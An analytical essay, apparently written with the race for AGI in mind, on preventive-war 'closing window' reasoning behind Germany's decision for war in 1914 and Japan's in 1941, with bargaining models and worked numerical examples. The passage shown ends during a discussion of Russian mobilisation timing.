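# Closing windows before the wars of 1914 and 1941, and the comparison with AGI

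## The two wars and the idea of a closing window

In August 1914 Germany went to war with Russia and France, and in December 1941 Japan went to war with the United States and Britain. Officials in Berlin expected the Russian army to become too strong to fight within about three years. Officials in Tokyo expected to run out of oil while the American navy outgrew their own. Both groups argued that war was probably coming anyway and that their country would do better to fight soon than to wait. Both countries lost, and scholars have disagreed ever since about how much the fear of decline influenced each decision.

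Political scientists say a state faces a closing window when it believes that it can still fight with some hope of success but soon will not be able to. A government might reason the same way if it expected a rival's artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, to leave it permanently inferior. How relevant two wars over armies, oil and warships are to that case depends first on what happened in them.

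### Preventive war, pre-emptive war and windows

A government starts a preventive war because it expects a later war, or later bargaining, to go worse as a rival grows stronger. The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the logic as "better now than later". A government starts a pre-emptive war because it believes the enemy is about to attack, and it wants to strike first. In Levy's account, a government that pre-empts does not want war but feels it has no choice, while a government with a preventive motive wants war soon because it fears a worse one later.

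Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt was preventive. Egypt had bought a large quantity of Czech arms in 1955, and Israel struck before those arms could make the Egyptian army much stronger. Israel's attack in June 1967 was mainly pre-emptive, because Egyptian troops had already moved into the Sinai desert and Israeli officials feared an imminent attack and thought that whoever struck first would gain a great deal. There was also a preventive motive in 1967, since Israeli officers reckoned that the Arab armies on their borders were growing by the day.

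A window of opportunity is a period in which a state believes it can still fight with a tolerable chance of success. A window of vulnerability is a period, present or expected, in which a state believes a rival could defeat or coerce it. In 1933 Germany had barely begun to rearm, and its new leaders knew that France could still beat them. Germany was in a window of vulnerability, which gave France a window of opportunity if it wished to fight. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, later said that France should have attacked while it could.

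Windows open and close because of power shifts, which are changes over time in what each side could expect to win by fighting. The declining state is the one expected to lose relative strength, and the rising state is the one expected to gain it. Decline here is purely relative. Germany enlarged its army considerably in 1912 and 1913, but its generals still saw it as the declining state because they expected Russia to grow faster. The danger can also come from several rivals combined. Levy points out that German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia on its own for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together.

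### Germany's road to war

By 1914 the great powers of Europe were divided between the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy and the Entente of Russia, France and Britain. Germany lay between France and Russia, and its planners meant to defeat one before turning on the other. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until shortly after 1905, proposed to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising, and then send the troops east. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, dropped the invasion of the Netherlands but still planned to defeat France before Russia. In 1913 he cancelled the alternative plan to deploy mainly in the east. Oliver Stein's encyclopedia article *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, in 1914-1918-online, explains that from then on Germany could not fight Russia without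 attacking France first.

The General Staff wrote these plans but did not govern. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg directed policy, and the Prussian War Ministry, which followed his requirements, set the size and equipment of the army. The job of coordinating them all fell to Emperor Wilhelm II alone, and Stein judges that it overwhelmed him. Chiefs of the General Staff had called for preventive war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and the political leadership refused each time. Yet the same leadership approved the operational plans, which left a future chancellor very few options once mobilisation began.

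The July Crisis, the five weeks of diplomacy between the Sarajevo murders and general war, went as follows.

| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife in Sarajevo. |
| 5 July | Count Hoyos, an envoy from Vienna, arrives in Berlin. Wilhelm promises full support even if Russia fights, a promise known as the "blank cheque". |
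| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers, with the Hungarian prime minister dissenting, agree to send Serbia demands that it will almost certainly refuse. |
| 23 July | Vienna delivers its ultimatum, with 48 hours to reply, as the French president leaves Russia by sea. |
| 25–26 July | Russia secretly orders its first preparations for mobilisation. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
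| 29–30 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary, then orders full mobilisation. |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |

The Open University's *The July Crisis* describes these weeks as a chain reaction, which fits the last ten days fairly well but the first three weeks badly. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, decisions rested almost entirely with Vienna and Berlin until 23 July, and they deliberately hid their plans from most other governments. Most of the men involved did not want a European war but were willing to risk one.

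### Japan's road to war

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 without managing to end the war, and it depended on imported oil. When Germany overran France and the Netherlands in 1940, their colonies in South-East Asia lost most of their protection. That July, Prince Fumimaro Konoe's cabinet adopted a policy of finishing the war in China while advancing to the south. The dates below come largely from *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, part of a post-war series of Japanese monographs.

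| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1940 | Japan signs the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy, and occupies northern French Indochina. It also opens talks with the Dutch East Indies about oil. |
| 13 April 1941 | Japan and the Soviet Union sign a neutrality pact, which makes a move south look safer. |
| 18 June | The talks with the Dutch East Indies fail. |
| 2 July | A conference before the emperor approves the occupation of southern Indochina. |
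| 26–27 July | The United States and Britain freeze Japanese assets, and the Dutch East Indies follow. An embargo cuts off Japan's main supplies of oil. |
| 6 September | A second conference before the emperor agrees to prepare for war while negotiations go on. |
| 16–18 October | Konoe resigns. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, succeeds him, and the new government re-examines the September decision. |
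| 5 November | A third conference approves two final sets of proposals to Washington, and the navy receives orders to be ready by early December. |
| 26 November | Japanese aircraft carriers sail towards Hawaii. In Washington, Secretary of State Cordell Hull gives Japan's envoys an American counter-proposal. |
| 1 December | A fourth conference decides on war. |
| 7 December | Japanese aircraft attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. |

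The monograph describes Japan's occupation of southern Indochina as a miscalculation. Japan acted partly to make the Dutch yield on oil, but the occupation brought on the embargo that stopped the oil. Japan's own policy in July 1941 had therefore created the time pressure its leaders faced that autumn. Similarly, before 1914, Germany's army laws provoked a larger Russian and French expansion.

Power in Tokyo was even more divided than in Berlin. The prime minister led a cabinet that included a war minister and a navy minister, both serving officers in 1941. The army and navy also had their own chiefs of staff, who formed Imperial General Headquarters and were outside the cabinet's control. Ministers and chiefs did most of their bargaining at Liaison Conferences. The government and the armed services then ratified major decisions at an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting before Emperor Hirohito.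 By then, the men who disagreed about a plan had usually settled on its wording. The policy of 5 November followed the usual order. A Liaison Conference drafted it on the 1st, the cabinet adopted it on the 4th, and the Imperial Conference approved it the next day.

### Windows as a cause of war

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the fullest case that windows cause wars. His *Causes of War* lists fluctuations in relative power among five conditions that raise the risk of war. The other four are false optimism, first-strike advantages, easy conquest, and situations in which one conquest makes the next one easier.

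The declining state gains by fighting early, but the rising state gains by waiting and should be willing to make concessions for the delay. In his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that these pressures do not cancel out because windows also damage the diplomacy the rising state could use to gain time. The rising state's promises are less credible because it will be stronger when the time comes to keep them, which theorists call the commitment problem. The declining state is in a hurry, so negotiations end early and warnings arrive late. It also takes diplomatic risks it would otherwise avoid, since war now seems more tolerable than war later, and these risks can lead to a war it would have preferred not to fight. The rising state has reason to hide its grievances until it is strong, and if it expects an attack, it may mobilise early and make the attack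 more likely.

A closing window is a stronger motive for war when people believe that attacking is easy. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that a modest change in the size of armies is alarming only if the larger army can then conquer the smaller one. European soldiers before 1914 thought it could, despite the machine gun, barbed wire and the evidence of recent wars. If the German General Staff had trusted its own defences, it would have had much less to fear from 1917. Van Evera concludes that the First World War was "in part" preventive. He also finds it pre-emptive "in some modest measure", because Russia and France hurried to mobilise and Germany had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège before its defenders were ready.

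Van Evera also claims in his lecture notes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany, suspected the same when he compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. The claim matters for both cases because, if Van Evera is right, a government can go to war over a window that does not exist.

Levy is more cautious about the causal claim. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive, because treating "preventive war" as a type of war builds the explanation into the name, and he knows of no war for which the motive alone was sufficient. His caution is justified here, since German leaders wanted a wider empire as well as safety, and Japanese leaders wanted a new order in East Asia led by Japan. We therefore need to ask separately whether the leaders believed a window was closing, whether they were right, and whether they would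 have kept the peace without that belief. Leaders could sincerely hold the belief and be wrong, or be right about the balance of power and want war for another reason.

### What the leaders left behind

The evidence for what these men believed includes memoranda, telegrams, handwritten notes, minutes of meetings, diaries, and recollections from after the defeats. When an ambassador reported that he was urging restraint on Vienna, Wilhelm wrote beside the report that the Serbs must be dealt with, and soon. The minutes include those of the Austro-Hungarian ministers' council of 7 July 1914. *Japan's Decision for War* (1967) collects the records of Japan's 1941 policy conferences in English.

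Documents from the time are the best of this evidence, but the people who wrote them usually wanted something. The German General Staff spent 1912 and 1913 asking for a larger army, and alarming forecasts about Russia helped its case. Van Evera notes that members of the German elite sometimes admitted in private that the country was in less danger than the public was told. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the Foreign Office, remarked in 1910 that if Germany did not conjure up a war, nobody else would. Minutes of formal conferences have a different weakness, because speakers at an Imperial Conference were defending a policy already agreed. Their words are better evidence of which arguments they thought respectable than of what had persuaded them.

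Recollections need even more care, because after defeat the people who wrote them could be blamed for the war. Someone accused of starting a war can say that the enemy's growing strength left him no choice, or that somebody else pressed for it. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* comes close to the first defence when it lists the embargo among the causes that "ultimately forced oil-hungry Japan to go to war". Gottlieb von Jagow, Germany's foreign secretary in 1914, offered a version of the second. He recalled after the war that Moltke had told him in May 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and had proposed that Jagow provoke a war before then.

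Jagow's account of the forecast is believable, since Moltke had already said of war in December 1912, "the sooner the better", but his account of who wanted what is less reliable. Moltke had died in 1916 and could not reply. Jagow himself had told one of his ambassadors, in a telegram of 18 July 1914, that he did not desire a preventive war, but that if the conflict should offer itself, Germany ought not to shirk it.

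## Why a shift in power can make war look better than any deal

Jagow claimed not to want a preventive war, and Russia had every reason to avoid one before its army was ready. Two governments in that position ought to be able to strike a bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. To explain a war between rational governments, we therefore have to show both that one of them expected to gain from it and why that government could not gain more by bargaining.

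### Why a settlement should exist

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Either can force a fight, which costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each person. Any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight would.

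The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose a state would win a war with probability *p*, and each side's cost of fighting is measured as a share of what is at stake. Both sides would then rather settle than fight if the settlement gives this state a share between *p* minus its own cost and *p* plus its rival's cost. Higher costs widen this range.

Such a range exists as long as the leaders do not enjoy gambling with the state's fortunes and the stake is divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because governments can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also doubts it, because even if only one side can have the prize, both would prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war, since a lottery destroys nothing. But the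 loser of the lottery could refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a bargain. The first is that they may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In 1903 the Tsar and his advisers refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and a better idea of how well their own army would fight. But Japan could not easily correct the Russians, who had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

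The commitment problem can arise even when nobody is misinformed. Powell thinks scholars have neglected it in favour of private information, and uses the approach of war in 1939 to show why that matters. After Germany annexed Austria, the senior official at the British Foreign Office still thought Hitler might be satisfied with Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate him. British leaders became readier to fight as they learned more about Hitler's aims, which is hard to explain if ignorance was preventing a deal.

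### A two-state example

Suppose two states are dividing a province's revenue, which is worth 1 in every period. Both value revenue in the next period at 0.9 times revenue now, a ratio economists call the discount factor. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. A war settles ownership for good and costs each side 2. The declining state would win with probability 0.6 if it fought now, but only 0.4 from the next period onwards. Both governments know all of this.

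War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the declining state and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the rising state. A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each. Any permanent split that gave the declining state between 0.4 and 0.8 of the revenue would leave both better off than a war.

But nobody can make the arrangement permanent. From the next period, fighting is worth only 4 − 2 = 2 to the declining state. The rising state can then cut the declining state's share to 0.2 of the revenue, which is also worth 2, and the declining state will accept this because fighting would bring no more. To prevent a war, the rising state can at most hand over the entire revenue now, while it is still weak. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, which fights because war is worth 4.

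The war is also bad for the rising state, which gets 2 from it. If it could have avoided war by giving up all the revenue in the first period, it would have had 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. It would promise a fair share of future revenue to avoid the war, but both governments know that it would have no reason to keep the promise.

By Fearon's formula, the declining state attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor and *c* is the declining state's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.54 − 0.4 = 0.14 and the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so it attacks.

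Both governments in this example judge the balance of power correctly, and the war happens partly because they agree about it. The declining state fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack later. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

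The rising state need not be unusually greedy either. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have wished to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a somewhat bolder Russian policy, and Russian leaders would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever their original intentions. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it alone produced the war, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

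A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In older balance-of-power diplomacy, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their incentive to attack it. The declining state could also solve the problem if it could commit to fighting in the next period rather than accepting worse terms, because its rival would then gain nothing by demanding more. But when the next period arrives, fighting is no better for the declining state than giving in, so its threat is no more believable than the rising state's promise.

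### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table shows the original example with only the named change. In every row, the rising state makes the most generous offer it can in the first period.

| Assumption changed | War now | Most generous peace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 2.8 | Fight |
| Later chance of winning is 0.55 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 2) = 4.15 | Wait |
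| Shift reverses after one period | 6 − 2 = 4 | At least 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 | Wait |
| Shift has only one chance in four of happening | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 | Wait |
| Chance of winning is 0.25 now and 0.05 later | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Wait |
| War costs each side 50 | 6 − 50 = −44 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Wait |

The most obvious factor is the size of the shift. The declining state fights only if it expects its chance of winning to drop below about 0.53 in the next period. If it expects a drop to 0.55, one period of generous concessions makes up for the loss.

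The same calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose the chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but over four periods, losing 0.05 in each. War is worth 4 and peace 4.15 at the first step, and 2.5 and 2.8 at the last, so the state waits each time. It ends up as weak as in the original example, but fighting is never the better choice. Levy adds two reasons for leaders to fear a rapid shift. They may not know how far the rival will rise, and so judge by how fast it is rising now. They also have less time to find allies, build up their own forces or reach an accommodation.

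A temporary shift is less dangerous because the declining state can wait for it to pass. Suppose its chance of winning falls to 0.4 for one period and then returns to 0.6. Even if the rising state took all the revenue in the bad period, the declining state could fight a war worth 4 to it in the next. That prospect is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 one period earlier, more than the 2 it would get by fighting while weak. Levy considers this kind of expectation critical to British policy in the mid-1930s, when leaders thought Germany's military advantage would pass and chose appeasement.

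If the shift is uncertain, the declining state weighs a future in which war is worth 2 to it against one in which war is still worth 4. In this example, it fights if it thinks the probability of the shift is above one third. The threshold would be higher for a smaller shift or a weaker state. Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about a possible American lead in AI. They argue that the United States could more easily reassure rivals who doubted that AI could bring decisive power, or who expected to catch up later.

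A state whose present chance of winning is low enough will wait, however bad its prospects. In the example the threshold is 0.3, because below that a single period of full revenue is worth more to the state than a war. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, gives a similar reason why weaker states rarely act on the fear of decline. He notes that very strong states have little reason to act on it either, since a weak but growing rival does not threaten them yet. The motive should therefore be strongest in states that can probably win now but may well be unable to later.

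A higher cost of war makes both war and peace worse for the declining state. Doubling the cost from 2 to 4 reduces the value of war now from 4 to 2. It also weakens the declining state's threats in the next period, so the rising state can take everything, and the value of peace falls from 2.8 to 1. War remains the better choice until the cost reaches 5. Above 6, fighting now is worse than surrendering the whole revenue for ever, so no shift in power could justify it. Nuclear retaliation could plausibly impose a cost of that order. But Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what is at stake, so the same casualties would count as a smaller cost for a government that thought it was fighting for national survival than for one fighting over a province.

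The example also assumes that the rising state will use all the strength it gains, whereas real leaders have to guess whether it will. Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger where there is an old rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute, because leaders have more reason to think that the other side will exploit its advantage. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century and Britain did not fight to prevent it, so the shift in power cannot have been enough by itself to cause a war.

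*Hedging for Better Bets* extends this with a model in which the declining state is unsure whether its interests conflict with its rival's. It can respond with limited containment, meaning measures short of war. This reduces the rival's incentive to fake friendliness, which makes cooperative behaviour better evidence of good intentions. Even if the power shift is large, a rational state in this model starts a preventive war only when it knows that its rival's aims are incompatible with its own.

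### When no division of the gains would keep the peace

The example assumes that the rising state dictates terms once it is stronger. Powell looked for a condition that does not depend on which side has the advantage in bargaining. A temporarily strong state will keep the peace only if the rising state can offer it at least what it could get by fighting. The rising state can give up everything in the present period and promise a share of the future, but nobody will believe a promise to accept less than it could win by fighting once it is strong. If the most it can credibly offer is still worth less than fighting, war follows.

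He compares two quantities. The first is how much more the rising state could get by fighting later than by fighting now, after discounting the later payoff. The second is what peace saves, which is the total value of the stake minus what both sides could get by fighting now. If the first is larger than the second, the states cannot keep the peace however they divide the gains.

The two-state example does not meet this condition. The value of war to the rising state goes up from 2 to 4, an increase of 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 after discounting, while peace saves 10 − (2 + 4) = 4. If the declining state could keep everything above the minimum its rival would accept, it would have 6 in the next period instead of 2. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the declining state would have no reason to fight.

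So the war in the example depends partly on the assumption that the rising state takes everything that peace saves. That may be realistic, since a state that has become stronger will usually try to, but it is an assumption about bargaining and not just about power. War would follow however the two states divided that saving only if the declining state's later chance of winning fell below about 0.13. If it fell to 0.1, for example, the rising state could get 7 by fighting and would leave the declining state at most 3. Peace would then be worth no more than 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the declining state.

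Powell also works out what his condition requires if war destroys a fixed fraction of the stake and both states care almost as much about the future as about the present. If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a shift of more than 0.11 in the probability of winning is enough to cause war. If it destroys a quarter, the shift has to exceed one third. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

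The condition covers more than slow changes in armies and economies. If a state could gain by striking first but keeps negotiating, it gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and Powell treats this as a sudden shift in power. Concessions can also shift power if what is conceded is a source of strength, as with Czechoslovakia in 1938. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad. Fearon suggests that one of its main reasons was that Stalin could have used them to press for more.

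Even then, a concession need not lead to war. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over land that affects their chances of winning a war. If each small transfer changes those chances only slightly, the weaker side gives way a little at a time and the states never fight. War requires a transfer that changes the chances sharply, such as the loss of a mountain pass. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a substantial share of what the states are fighting over, this change has to be fairly large to make war certain.

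### Shifts that a government chooses and may conceal

The argument so far has taken the shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts happen because a government decides to invest in its armed forces. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, adds that economic growth rarely produces shifts of that size. This should be reassuring, because a government can decide not to arm.

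The shift in power between the same two states may happen only if the weaker one decides to arm. If it does not arm, it can limit its rival to 4 in a peace deal and keep 6 for itself. If it arms openly, its rival attacks at once and the weaker state gets only 2. It therefore chooses not to arm. Debs and Monteiro conclude that whenever both sides can see every investment, the threat of preventive war deters the build-up and the war never takes place.

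Secrecy removes that protection. If the weaker state could arm without being noticed, it would have 0.6 of the revenue in the first period and a position worth 8 in the next. Together these are worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, which is 1.8 more than it gets by not arming. It therefore has a motive to arm in secret whenever that would cost less than 1.8. In the formal appendix to their article, Debs and Monteiro likewise compare the discounted effect of arming with its cost. If arming would cost more than it gains, the rival can be confident that the weaker state won't arm, even without inspections.

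If arming is cheap enough to tempt a government, its rival has to act on suspicion. The rival knows that the government would like to finish a build-up before anyone can respond, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of one. A government that isn't arming can therefore be attacked because it can't prove that it isn't. In this model, being able to observe a government's preparations matters whether or not anyone trusts its intentions.

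The 1914 case fits the model awkwardly. German officials could see Russia's military expansion well enough to put a date on it, yet Russia carried on. The threat of a German attack could deter Russia only if Russian leaders took it seriously, as the model assumes they would. The model also assumes that a state can call off its build-up without suffering for it, which was hard to believe in a Europe where several powers were arming against each other.

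### What the calculation leaves out

All these calculations assume that the leaders' forecast is correct. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will actually fall to 0.55, but its generals believe it will fall to 0.4. By the figures in the table, they will choose war, reasoning correctly from a false forecast. Van Evera has this kind of error in mind when he suspects that most windows are imaginary. The possibility of such errors also makes the theory hard to test statistically. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that researchers need a measure of what leaders expected but usually have only a measure of the power states actually had.

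There is some evidence that leaders are bad at revising such estimates. If they reasoned as the theory requires, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this happening in an international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight. He concluded that governments may disagree about who would win more because of mistakes in reasoning than because of secret information.

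The calculation also treats each state as one person. Powell sketches a state with two factions, where the one in office expects a victory to help it stay there. That faction may refuse a settlement that would benefit the country, because it would rather have a large share of what is left after a war than a small share of what the country would have without one. Its domestic opponents cannot change its mind by promising to share power, since they cannot bind themselves to keep the promise once they are in office. This is another commitment problem, but it could cause a war even if the balance between the two countries never changed.

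Levy suggests that fear of a foreign rival and insecurity at home may often occur together, because economic decline can weaken an army and a ruling class at once. He notes that historians have often described the German and Austro-Hungarian elites in 1914 this way, as fearing both Russia and social democracy. He also expects the preventive motive to depend on how much soldiers influence policy.

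Staying at peace may itself be expensive. The states in the example pay for war but not for the armies that deter it. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. His government might then, he wrote, have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate reason for war, which is that a government may be confident it can deter its rival forever and still think defeating the rival would be cheaper.

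The example is worst at explaining why leaders fight when they will probably lose. A state with a 0.25 chance of winning should have waited, and Levy singles out Japan in 1941 as an important exception to the rule that weak states wait. He turns to psychology for an explanation. People who expect to lose what they have tend to take risks that they would refuse for the sake of a gain. They may prefer a small chance of keeping everything to the certainty of losing part of it, even when the gamble is worth less on average. Fearon assumes that leaders lack such preferences and doubts that many have had them, though Hitler may be an exception.

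Even a correct account of the incentives would not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war starts is partly a matter of chance. This applies to the commitment problem too, since leaders of a declining state may spend years with a reason to fight before a crisis gives them an occasion.

Levy also objects to models that treat power as a single quantity. The leaders of 1914 and 1941 had no figure like 0.6 or 0.4 to work from. German leaders worried mainly about Russian forces, and Japanese leaders about resources and American industry. Each government had to use what it could count to judge whether it could still win.

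## How Germany measured Russia's rise

The German General Staff judged Russia mainly by measures it could count, such as conscripts, army corps, railway lines and the days Russia would need to bring its army to the frontier. Most of these figures changed to Russia's advantage after 1909. But Russia was recovering from a very low point, and German generals who thought little of the existing Russian army feared the one they expected to face in 1917.

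### From collapse to recovery

Japan defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05, and a revolution followed in Russia. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) describes a Russian army in no condition to fight a great power. Russia had four years of poor harvests and tight budgets, and half the money for new equipment went to the navy. Peasant unrest forced the army to send several infantry divisions into the interior. Generals in Berlin and Vienna who wanted larger armies could hardly cite Russia as the reason.

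From 1909 a run of good harvests calmed the Russian countryside and raised revenue, much of which the government spent on rearmament. In 1910 it reorganised the army so that units could call up their reservists and reach wartime strength faster. The same reform moved troops eastwards, away from the tip of Russian Poland, and came with a cautious, defensive war plan. The reformers wanted an army that could fight in any direction, but Berlin and Vienna paid attention mainly to the faster mobilisation. In 1912 Russia adopted a much more aggressive plan, for an immediate invasion of both Germany and Austria-Hungary.

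*The Perception of Power* (Wohlforth 1987) argues that contemporaries saw the balance of power as most disturbed in 1905 and that it only began to even out in 1910. It suggests that German power peaked between about 1906 and 1909. On that view, Germany's decline from those years was partly the loss of an unusual advantage that Japan had given it by defeating Russia.

### The Great Programme and the German army laws

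The Russian legislature gave final approval to the Great Programme on 7 July 1914. Luntinen (1984), in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, describes the programme using reports by French military attachés, who had good access because they represented an allied army. Russia would raise its yearly intake of conscripts from 450,000 in 1913 to 585,000 in 1917, increasing the peacetime army from 1.28 million men to 1.7 million. The number of army corps in Europe would rise from 27 to 33, and each corps would have 108 guns instead of 96. If every corps had its full allotment, the total number of guns would grow by more than a third, from 2,592 to 3,564. Much of the expansion would come late. For example, the army planned to form 18 of the 26 new cavalry regiments in 1916 and 1917.

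Germany had begun expanding its own army earlier. For years its governments had put the navy first, and the Prussian War Ministry had resisted a much bigger army because it feared that extra men would lower the army's quality and make it less reliable against unrest at home. As a result, according to 1914-1918-online, Germany left many eligible men untrained. In the 1890s its standing army was smaller than France's, although its population was 50 percent larger.

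The German government shifted its priority from the navy to the army after the Moroccan crisis of 1911, when the fleet had proved a poor way to put pressure on France. It passed an army law in 1912 and another in 1913, after war in the Balkans had strengthened Russia's friends there. Moltke, influenced by his subordinate Erich Ludendorff, had started to demand a massive increase in the army at the end of 1912. The second law prompted France to lengthen military service from two years to three. Stevenson sees a less direct connection between the Balkan crisis and Russia's Great Programme.

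The timing briefly favoured Germany. In March 1914 Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg that the army had already made most of the increase required by the 1913 law. The French and Russian increases would take effect over the next few years. France had called up two new groups of conscripts at once when it lengthened military service, so two thirds of its soldiers were new recruits.

Germany would have found it hard to pay for another army increase. Spending on battleships and then on the army had pushed the Reich's finances into deficit. The government paid for the 1913 law with a one-off tax on wealth, which passed the Reichstag, the German parliament, only with Socialist support. Stevenson judges that Germany and Austria-Hungary would have found further rounds of spending politically much harder than Russia, France or Britain would have. But the nationalist German Defence League, which had 360,000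 affiliated members, had pressed for a larger increase than the 1913 law provided.

### French loans and Russian railways

Additional Russian soldiers would be of little use against the German plan if they arrived after France had fallen. In 1914 Russia had only thirteen railway lines to its frontiers with Germany and Austria-Hungary, while those two countries had thirty-two. Cvetkovski (2014) estimates in *Railways (Russian Empire)* that Russia needed at least twice as long as they did to mobilise its troops and concentrate them near the front.

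The delay came from limited railway capacity. Luntinen's French sources estimated that moving one army corps took about 130 trains. A double-tracked line could carry roughly 32 military trains a day and a single-tracked line about 14, so a corps occupied a double line for four days and a single line for more than nine. Only eight main lines ran from the interior to the frontier, so several corps had to share each one. The French General Staff calculated that Russia would gain four days by doubling two of these lines.

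French loans paid for much of the improvement. In 1913 France agreed to let Russia borrow 500 million francs a year, on condition that Russia built the strategic lines within four years. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the Russian prime minister and finance minister, had expected to build a few short lines, but the generals now wanted 5,330 kilometres. He tried to replace some of the strategic lines with ones more useful to the economy. The whole programme, including a similar length of commercial railway, came to about 11,000 kilometres and 2.5 billion francs.

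According to Stevenson, the agreement of December 1913 would have let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. He cites two letters from Moltke to Bethmann Hollweg, so the figure is good evidence of what the General Staff expected. Russia never had the chance to test whether it could achieve that speed of deployment.

The table compares these figures with the nearest German ones. The shares of double-tracked line come from Ham, in *War by train timetable*.

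| Measure | Russia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime army | 1.28 million in 1913, planned to reach 1.7 million in 1917 | Two increases, in 1912 and 1913, mostly complete by March 1914 |
| Artillery | 96 guns per corps, planned to rise to 108, with little mobile heavy artillery | A large lead in mobile heavy artillery |
| Lines to the hostile frontier | 13 | 32, counting Austria-Hungary's |
| Share of lines with double track in 1914 | 27 per cent | 38 per cent |
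| Time to mobilise and concentrate | A month or more | Half that or less |
| Money for expansion | Rising revenue and French loans | A budget in deficit and a one-off wealth tax |

Germany was still ahead of Russia on most measures in the table in 1914. But its planners worried about how fast Russia was catching up, because their plan for a two-front war depended on Russia remaining slow to mobilize.

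### Why a few days mattered so much

During the forty days set aside for defeating France, nearly the whole German army would be in the west, leaving the eastern provinces "virtually undefended" (Moran, *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, 2002). Germany could risk this only if Russia could not attack in strength before the troops returned from France.

By 1913 Russia was planning to attack well within the forty days. That August Yakov Zhilinsky, the Russian chief of staff, promised the French that he would have 800,000 men on the German border by the fifteenth day and would advance immediately afterwards. He would be attacking with only part of his army, however, and estimates of when Russia could start its main offensive ranged from the twenty-third day to the thirtieth.

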